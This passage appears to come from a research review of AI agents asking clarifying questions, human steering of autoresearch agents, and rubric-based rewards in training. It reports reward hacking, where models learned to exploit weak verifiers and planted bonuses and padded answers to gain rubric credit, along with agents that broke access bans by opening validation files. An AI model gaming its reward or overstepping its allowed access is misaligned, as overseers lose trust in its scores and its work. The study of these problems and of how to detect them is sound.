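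Knowing the constraints is still useful, despite the small figure for them. Agents finished just as many tasks without the constraints, so supplying them could hardly raise the completion rate. But every run that agents completed without them broke a rule that the full instructions would have stated. Even with the estimated answers, only 3.2% of runs would have both finished the task and followed the rules.

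These rules were mostly about what the agent may access. In a scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation files. The version without constraints omits this ban and tells the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. An agent that does so fails the check, which seems harsh. Asking helps so little here because an agent has little reason to ask about a ban it doesn't know exists.

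Pu and colleagues use "constraint" differently, to mean thresholds, methods and details such as the header colour. When the tool tasks left out such a detail, letting the agent ask raised success by 29 to 45 points, depending on the model. A missing prohibition is harder to notice than a missing colour because the request usually looks complete without it.

Huang and colleagues' estimates are optimistic because they assume that one question recovers all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had known it from the start. But the estimates also depend on how often these agents asked, so an agent that asked more readily could gain more.

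### The software around a model

How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in another harness, OpenClaw. Its estimated gain in tasks completed within the rules was 27.2 points in NullClaw and 0.4 in OpenClaw.

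NullClaw was not the better harness for asking in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). When nothing was missing, agents in NullClaw also asked roughly six percentage points more often than agents in other harnesses, so some of their questions were unnecessary. Excluding NullClaw, the harnesses differed less from one another than the models did.

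A sentence in the instructions can have a similar effect. Pu and colleagues kept the tool tasks the same but varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user. When the model couldn't ask questions, it met 39.3% of the intermediate goals.

| What the model read about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
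| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting beside you, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked the user without a description 62 more questions than it asked the very busy user, and its score was 6.6 points higher. Another 80 questions came with a further gain of only 2.3 points. Whether the last 80 were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time, which the experiment did not measure. The simulated user also never became impatient, however often the agent interrupted.

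### When an answer still helps

An early answer can prevent wasted work, but an agent often doesn't know what to ask until it has started. Trinh and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. It resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request and the chance to ask. For example, it couldn't ask which of seven similar rating columns to use before it had seen them. A list of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of these gaps, though the contradictions were easier to spot in advance.

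Waiting to ask is also risky, because the agent may build on a wrong assumption or do something it can't undo. Huang and colleagues give an example of good timing from a task about access to a shared folder. The agent listed its tools, read the existing policy, and asked which permissions the user wanted before it changed anything. A late question would have scored just as well in their estimates, which leave out any rule the agent broke before asking.

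*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that allows user input both before and during the work. The agent first asks about anything unclear, then shows the user a plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps and has to accept the plan before work begins. During the work, the user can take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and the agent can ask for help.

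Mozannar and colleagues instruct the agent to do its best by other means before asking the user for help. This suits an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, where the agent can tell that it is stuck, but is less suited to an ambiguous request, which the agent may misread and complete without getting stuck. They chose the wording by using the system informally, and they note that they had no data on when an interruption is justified.

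### Facts and skill

A user who answers an agent's question may supply a fact the agent could not have known, or may be better at the task. Magentic-UI's tests help separate these two possibilities. They used GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files or writing code. Each question has one correct answer that doesn't depend on the user's taste.

The agent completed 30.3% of 162 GAIA tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a smarter model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had side information about the task. The smarter user had no private facts, so the 12-point gain over working alone came from its skill. The gain may show only that a stronger model solves more questions, whichever role it plays. The agent could also take its final answer from the simulated user, in which case the user did the decisive part of the work.

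Side information raised completion by nearly 22 points over the agent working alone. The simulated user with this information is more like a requester who knows which spreadsheet is the right one. But the 9-point difference between the two simulated users has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the runs are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. The test is therefore stronger evidence that help raises completion than it is that facts help more than skill.

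Real users combine both kinds of help in ways that are hard to separate. Mozannar and colleagues imagine someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. If the user changes the plan, the agent does better, even though the request was never ambiguous.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained the openly available model Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. They gave it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap in the instructions and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added the share of gaps it had found. The agent that asked five questions, three of which found gaps, on a task with four gaps would score 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. The agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five gaps would score −2.6 if the other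 46 questions were all irrelevant.

They trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks from each field. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved, although training did not reward solving the task. Models trained on only one field also asked better questions in the other, though these gains were smaller.

The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognise what it can't resolve alone. But both fields used the same tool for asking and the same simulated human, so the model could have improved partly by learning which phrasings that human accepts.

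The reward also fixes in advance the penalty for an unnecessary question. On a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Someone waiting beside the agent might welcome such a question, but a busy person might not want to read six useless questions for each useful one. An agent trained with a penalty that suits one of these people would need some further way to adapt to the other.

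### People who have not decided what they want

These experiments measure how well an agent obtains an answer that already exists. Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the original instructions, and Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap without a single, objective resolution. Huang and colleagues assumed that the instructions would come back complete. GAIA's questions have fixed answers, and although Mozannar and colleagues also observed real users, that study was qualitative.

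The person who wants the spreadsheet formatted may never have thought about the header colour. If the agent asks, she may say "whatever looks good", or name a colour just to be helpful and dislike it once she sees it. Someone who asks for a count of quick pit stops may have no number of seconds in mind, and might want to see how the times are distributed before choosing a limit.

Missing answers compound in the same way as missed questions. Suppose a task's instructions leave out four details, and the requester has a settled answer for each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. An agent that asked about all four would get a complete set of answers only 41% of the time. The benchmarks therefore probably overstate how much an agent that asks every necessary question could learn from real people.

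They may also overstate the harm of guessing. A test that requires #87CEEB fails every other colour, but a person with no fixed preference might be equally happy with pale grey. In that case, the agent could sensibly choose a colour, mention the choice and make it easy to change.

A draft may also work better than a question for someone who hasn't decided what they want. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who have their own spreadsheets to work on. Some would use an agent that asks questions first, and others would use one that makes its own choices and then invites corrections. Each person would judge the finished spreadsheet, and the researchers would record how much time that person spent.

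## Research agents with an automatic score and with human steering

Research agents can get stuck even when they have all the information they need. They run an experiment, read the result and choose the next one, often for hours and with only a score to guide them. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (May 2026) describes an agent that ran 45 experiments without finding a reliable way to raise a small chat model's score. After about five minutes of human prompting, the same underlying model proposed two training recipes that scored much higher. The researcher had only asked it to look for something new, without supplying any missing facts or technical ideas.

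### Fifty slots and an automatic score

The agent had to improve SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a chat model with 360 million parameters. The training data consisted of pairs of answers, and GPT-4 had judged which answer in each pair was better. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the model more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other.

To measure progress, the agent used pairs held back from training. For each answer, it compared the trained model's probability of writing that text with the untrained model's:

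r = β log [P_trained(answer) / P_untrained(answer)]

Here β is a positive constant. The score is the share of pairs in which r is higher for the answer that GPT-4 preferred. Before training, r is zero for every answer, which counts as a score of 0.500. The model doesn't write anything during this test, so a trained model could score below 0.500 and still write answers that people like better.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In each round, it changed the training script, trained the model, and kept the change if the score rose. Prolific gave it 50 slots, but five failed before the agent could act. It mostly adjusted settings such as the learning rate and the exact form of the DPO loss. Experiment 18 scored 0.508, the only result above 0.500, but an attempt to recover that result scored 0.454. The agent judged each change on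 a single run, so it couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better recipe or from chance. Its final recipe scored 0.492.

After experiment 10, the agent wrote that it should try other kinds of changes, including LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. It never tried LoRA in the remaining 40 slots.

### Two recipes from a conversation

A researcher then gave the results to Claude Opus 4.7 in a new session and asked it to review them and propose something the agent hadn't explored. Claude proposed using LoRA and training only on pairs where GPT-4 had rated one answer at least two points above the other. This recipe scored 0.628. Without further prompting, Claude doubled the rank of the LoRA matrices from 32 to 64, which lets them change the model more, and the score rose to 0.648.

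Prolific retrained the model on the full data with each recipe. It then had 305 people compare answers to 50 everyday prompts, such as a request for a haiku or a message to someone going through a breakup. The participants didn't know which model had written each answer. The 1,507 comparisons covered every pairing of five models: the untrained model, one trained with the default DPO recipe, one with the agent's best recipe, and two with the steered recipes. The table gives the main results from Prolific's technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, excluding ties.

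| Recipe | Compared with | Comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Untrained model | 52.7% | 44.2% to 61.0% |
| Agent's best | Untrained model | 52.1% | 43.2% to 60.8% |
| Steered, rank 32 | Untrained model | 66.4% | 57.6% to 74.2% |
| Steered, rank 64 | Untrained model | 59.7% | 50.9% to 67.9% |
| Steered, rank 32 | Agent's best | 51.2% | 42.6% to 59.7% |
| Steered, rank 64 | Agent's best | 46.4% | 37.9% to 55.1% |
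| Steered, rank 64 | Steered, rank 32 | 52.1% | 43.2% to 60.9% |

Prolific's article emphasises that only the steered recipes clearly beat the untrained model. But the steered recipes did not beat the agent's own best recipe. In the two pairings that compared them, people chose a steered recipe 123 times and the agent's best 129 times.

These results are hard to reconcile. The rank-32 recipe won 66.4% of its comparisons with the untrained model, and the agent's best recipe won 52.1%. If each recipe had a single Bradley-Terry score, those rates would imply that the rank-32 recipe beats the agent's best about 64% of the time, but it won only 51.2% of their direct comparisons. The scores Prolific fitted to all ten pairings together implied a win rate of about 53%. The human prompting raised the automatic score substantially, but there is little evidence that people preferred the resulting model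 to the one the agent had found alone.

The intervals are probably also a little too narrow, because they treat every rating as independent even though three people rated each pair of answers. The rank-64 recipe's lower limit against the untrained model is only 50.9%, so a slightly wider interval could include 50%, and the recipe would no longer have a clear win. Raters who saw the same two answers agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.24.

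### The score and the judges

The rank-64 recipe had the highest automatic score, but the rank-32 recipe came first in the combined human ranking. Prolific attributes this to the source of the labels, GPT-4, which tends to favour long, structured answers. Larger LoRA matrices can match that preference more closely, but beyond some point people find the answers too long or too stiff.

This is plausible, but the results hardly need an explanation. When people compared the two recipes directly, they chose the rank-64 one slightly more often. The technical report calls the two statistically separable, but its table marks this comparison as noisy. Length alone doesn't explain people's choices. The higher-scoring model's answers were 1.39 times as long where people agreed with the score and 1.23 times as long where they disagreed. In one example, the rank-64 model answered the haiku request by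 repeating lines about "autumn leaves", a fault that GPT-4 would presumably also have penalized.

The disagreement about the untrained model is more informative. It had a better automatic score than both the default recipe and the agent's best, but it came last in the combined human ranking. One reason may be that the score never tests the model's own writing. Another may be that the scores seem to come from the short runs during the search, whereas people judged models that Prolific had retrained for longer.

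Prolific reports a Spearman rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and the human ranking of the four trained recipes. With d as the difference between a recipe's two ranks, and n as the number of recipes, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two recipes, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Of the 24 possible orderings of four recipes, four give 0.80 or more: the identical one and the three that swap one pair of neighbours. A meaningless score would therefore reach at least 0.80 one time in six. Including the untrained model lowers the correlation to 0.60.

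### Could a script have sent the prompt?

A script could have sent the researcher's request after every ten experiments, or whenever the score stopped rising. Prolific recommends scripting such a check-in. The request prompted the agent to use what it already knew about LoRA.

The conversation also changed more than the wording of the prompt, since Claude saw the whole history in a new session and could combine two large changes at once. Prolific didn't test the agent with more time but no request, or with the same request sent by a program, so the experiment lacks the same control as the retried freelance jobs. Prolific acknowledges that it tested only one run and didn't vary the prompt. It also sells access to human participants, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that agents need people.

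*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) tested automatic steering on Karpathy's original task, training a small language model to predict text. The score is in bits per byte, where lower is better. The agent alone reduced the score by 0.009 on average. In a second version, another process using the same model intervened every five experiments, freezing settings that had stopped helping and writing advice on what to try next. The average reduction was 0.006, no better than with the agent alone. When the process also rewrote the search program, for example to stop the agent repeating recent choices, the reduction was 0.045.

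Each version had only three runs, and one of the three with a rewritten program improved by just 0.011. But the large gains in the other two show that a search can change direction without a person. Written advice had no reliable effect, which makes it less certain that the wording of Prolific's prompt caused the improvement.

The timing of guidance may also matter. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, studied an agent that was improving a model of wildfires. They added a paragraph to its initial instructions telling it to borrow ideas from other fields. The agent combined ideas sooner but still stopped after one shallow pass, with no better result. Prolific's request, by contrast, came after the agent had got stuck and had results to review.

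In *Pando* (2026), researchers logged 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours. They considered the most important to be a suggestion, after almost four hours, to "try radical approaches". The suggestion ended a period of small adjustments, although the agent thought of the successful approach itself. The researchers also encouraged it to try a specific method it had set aside, but that didn't help. Their main contribution may have been to notice that progress had stalled, which a program could also detect from a flat score. But *Pando* has no comparison run without the suggestion.

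### Human ideas when progress is measurable

A larger experiment at Anthropic tested human direction with a comparison group. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or complying with disguised harmful requests. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

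closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve. They could therefore test many ideas against a measurable target.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see their results and revise their methods, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods differed only through random error, the highest score would be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With four methods, about the number of human proposals per behaviour,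 it would be about one.

Anthropic's summary says that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for the human researchers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first averages the agents' best results across runs and the second averages all the human proposals. The same summary says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead of treating this as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine them.

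Their test of steering is more relevant here. They started 30 new runs from a human-written idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents given an idea had to try it first but could then improve or abandon it. Both groups reached similar scores. This is better evidence than Prolific's single run, but it concerns specific ideas given at the start, not a request to reconsider after progress has stalled. Agents in both groups also began with the same survey of published research, so even those without a human-written idea had many human ideas to draw on.

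Chen and colleagues also tried using a language model to make the agents' proposals more original. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique. In two further runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, the language model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough. The agents' benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In simulated conversations that the agents had not optimised for, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

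People may contribute more by supplying material for the work than by giving broad feedback. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an agent designed a benchmark meant to be difficult for other models, so lower scores meant more success. Without human feedback, three models scored 90, 84 and 80 on one such benchmark. Broad feedback on the agent's proposal lowered the top score to 84.4 and barely changed the other two. When people curated the material the agent worked from, the scores fell to 43.5, 51.2 and 39.1. The agent ran only once without feedback, so chance could explain some of the difference, and a harder benchmark isn't necessarily a better one.

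### Interventions in everyday research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that over the previous six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier produced the estimate from tasks whose outcome it could establish. Unlike Anthropic's benchmarks, these tasks didn't share one score that an agent could keep improving.

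OpenAI concludes that agents still need substantial human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. The 55% figure alone can't establish this. If people intervened in 55% of all such tasks, regardless of how the agent was doing, then 55% of the successes would include an intervention even if none of the interventions helped. Measuring the benefit would require a comparison with similar tasks on which nobody intervened. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the agents were mostly working on questions people had chosen.

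### A research question with no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a measurable target. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

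The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Like Prolific's agent, it listed alternatives but didn't try them. A repeat of the other project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

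The evidence covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have published the reviews so that others can check them.

The agents received feedback from other AI systems. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults the human reviewers later found, such as hand-picked examples. However, it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A person might have told them which criticism required starting again. But during the runs, people only fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, so the study didn't test whether human research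 advice would have improved the papers.

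## Written rubrics used as a fixed reward

A language model can score even a research paper by checking it against a rubric. Upwork used its rubrics only to grade finished freelance jobs, but developers also use rubrics as a fixed reward in training.

The best argument for using a rubric this way is scale, because a person writes it once and a model can then mark every answer against it, whereas a comment on a draft improves only that draft. In a training run at Scale AI, a small model wrote about a million answers to medical questions, and another model marked each one on roughly 26 criteria. The run took about a day and a half. At a minute per criterion, people would have needed more than 400,000 hours to do the marking. A rubric is also easier to inspect than a reward model fitted to comparisons, because anyone can read the criteria and object to one of them.

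### From criteria to a score

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A model called the verifier reads the answer and gives each criterion a mark g, which is 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

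R = [Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w|

Suppose the owner of the outdoor shop writes three criteria for the jacket page: it explains how waterproof the jacket is (weight 5), it explains the sizing (3), and it contains a joke (−2). A page that covers waterproofing, leaves out sizing and contains a joke earns 5 points out of 10, a reward of 0.5. Deleting the joke adds 2 points and raises the reward to 0.7. Keeping the joke and adding the sizing adds 3 points and raises it to 0.8.

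Training favours answers that score above the average for their group, which is often 16 answers to the same request. It would therefore favour a page with sizing and a joke over a page with neither. The owner made that trade-off when she chose the weights, before she had seen either page.

### The reported gains

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI introduced the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. For comparison, they also trained the same model on a judge's direct scores from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice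 science questions.

In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score, which worked better overall than a weighted sum of separate marks. GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the HealthBench grades, so a model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done well on the test too. GPQA-Diamond questions have correct answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

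Another experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the information in the reference answer.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

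Giving the judge a reference answer added about 8 points, as did giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. A rubric written from a reference answer added 12. A model given a reference answer wrote criteria about as useful as those written by people.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible method from Alibaba called OpenRS. A judge model compares two answers, lists their differences, and writes weighted criteria about them. It then marks each criterion from −2 to 2, depending on which answer is better and by how much, and the reward is the weighted average. For example, a jacket page that is clearly better on waterproofing (weight 5, mark 2) and slightly worse on tone (weight 3, mark −1) scores (10 − 3) / 8, or about 0.88. Only the written guideline for choosing and weighting the criteria stays fixed.

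A model trained with OpenRS averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with an ordinary reward model and 69.4 for one trained with a version of OpenRS that scored each answer separately. One benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, accounted for over 70% of the improvement over the ordinary reward model, and the score on another, EQ-Bench, fell by a point.

### Marks that stronger judges rejected

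A higher rubric score may mean that the answers are better, or only that the model has learned to exploit the scoring, which is called reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested for reward hacking by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test questions in each field. The panel used the same rubrics as the verifier but had no influence on training.

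The researchers then calculated an exploitation rate. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the answers gain credit for criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

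| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel: medicine | Agreement with the panel: science | Exploitation rate: medicine | Exploitation rate: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

Late in training, the weak verifier gave most of its new credit for criteria that the panel judged the answers had not met. The verifier's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate rose by about as much.

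The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, which leaves mistakes as a larger share of the new credit. HealthBench provides a separate check on whether the answers got worse. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was 31.6% at step 450. Later training with the weak verifier therefore undid some of the earlier gain, but the model still finished well above where it started.

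The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the specific one.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks with about 3,200 marks from human experts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong verifier scored about 80 and the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, so the strong verifier was about as accurate as the panel by this measure. Some of the exploitation recorded under the strong verifier may therefore be the panel's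 mistakes.

### What the rubrics left out

A second problem remained even with a better verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows how the ratings changed when the researchers compared the same two models on HealthBench questions.

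| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers covered more of the rubric but also contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. The share of claims that were false hardly changed as answers met more of the criteria.

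The rubrics did little to reward brevity. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The formula allows negative weights, but every weight in these rubrics was positive, so answers earned points for obeying a prohibition, such as one against inventing eligibility rules.

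An expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about pitfalls from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires anticipating how the model will fail, which often takes human expertise.

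This explanation is plausible but untested, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics that put more weight on errors and padding. They suggest that the milder results on HealthBench reflect its more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight is on what an answer should not contain. But the model was never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings in the table didn't see them. A simpler explanation is that the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions were shorter, at 3,444 characters.

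The judges without the rubric also had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they count against the style the trained model had learned. Different instructions might have produced a smaller gap.

All of these judges were models, so the 78.4% is not direct evidence of what people would prefer. The comparison with human experts covered judgments on individual criteria, not choices between two whole answers. Patients might welcome the more complete answers, or they might not finish reading them.

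A person reading a few of the answers during training could have complained about their length, even though no criterion covered it. A fixed rubric doesn't allow this kind of correction, and researchers have tried several ways to compensate.

### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) updates the rubric while the model learns. The rubric starts with criteria written by people. At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, such as avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration". The next reward uses both the old and new criteria.

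The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With criteria added by comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| With criteria added by comparison with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |

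The fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after the adjustment for length. This fits the finding that rubric training favours long answers. The added criteria improved the adjusted rate by 2 to 4 points, so they seem to have helped, though much less than one would think from the unadjusted figures.

This method adds no further human judgement during training. People write the starting rubrics, and a model decides what is missing. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also uses a model to compare alternative rubrics using pairs of synthetic answers, and it discourages unnecessary criteria. The paper acknowledges that this model may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code.

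### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the rubric as written but hides a random part of it at each training step. A model might learn, for example, to open every answer with a bulleted summary because this always satisfies the criterion "well-organized". If training ignores that criterion half the time, the summary earns credit less reliably. The method scores all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

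Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If training hides each criterion with a probability of 50%, it hides both of two similar criteria only 25% of the time. A version that hides similar criteria together worked better.

GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the results. The table shows Claude's scores for the study's largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

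| Field | Criteria hidden | Highest score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria reduced the late decline by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It barely changed the highest score in medicine and raised the highest score in science by only 2 points. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points more than the late average with hidden criteria. To find that peak, a developer needs a more reliable judge than the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, but it is only needed to mark occasional tests.

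This method needs no new human input, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. The stronger judge also graded answers using rubrics, so the test shows less exploitation of the verifier but provides little evidence about qualities the rubrics omit.

### Detecting hacking

A developer could also leave the reward unchanged and watch for signs that it has stopped working. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare each token's probability with and without the rubric, much as self-distillation does with a user's comment. The gap narrows as the model learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the verifier's own scores rose almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the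 gap to decide when to stop training. But the method compares the model's answers with answers written to the same rubric, so it can't detect that the rubric leaves out conciseness.

In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 according to the panel when it had the rubric in its prompt. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score above 0.38 when the model had to answer without the rubric. This comparison between guidance and reward is somewhat uneven. About half of the rubrics' weight was on specific facts that the answer had to state, so the guidance gave the model much of the answer as well as the standard for judging it.

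In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made hacking easier to study by planting a known flaw in the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It found the flaw sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the medical run with a bonus for self-praise, the HealthBench score fell from 42.8% before training to 36.1% after. Training without the bonus raised it to 47.4%.

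The researchers also built a language model agent that reads training logs to find when hacking begins. Five of them checked the reference dates for these starting points by reading outputs without knowing the dates, so people helped set the standard for the agent. Real flaws are harder to study than planted ones because nobody knows in advance what to look for.

### People revising the rubric

OpenRS involves more human judgement than the other remedies. Experts wrote the first version of its guideline, and a program then searched for changes that improved the judge's agreement with people on about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers. For particular domains, experts also examine cases where the judge disagreed with people, resolve the ambiguous ones, and approve changes to the guideline. This is a form of correction that changes the standard for all later answers instead of one draft.

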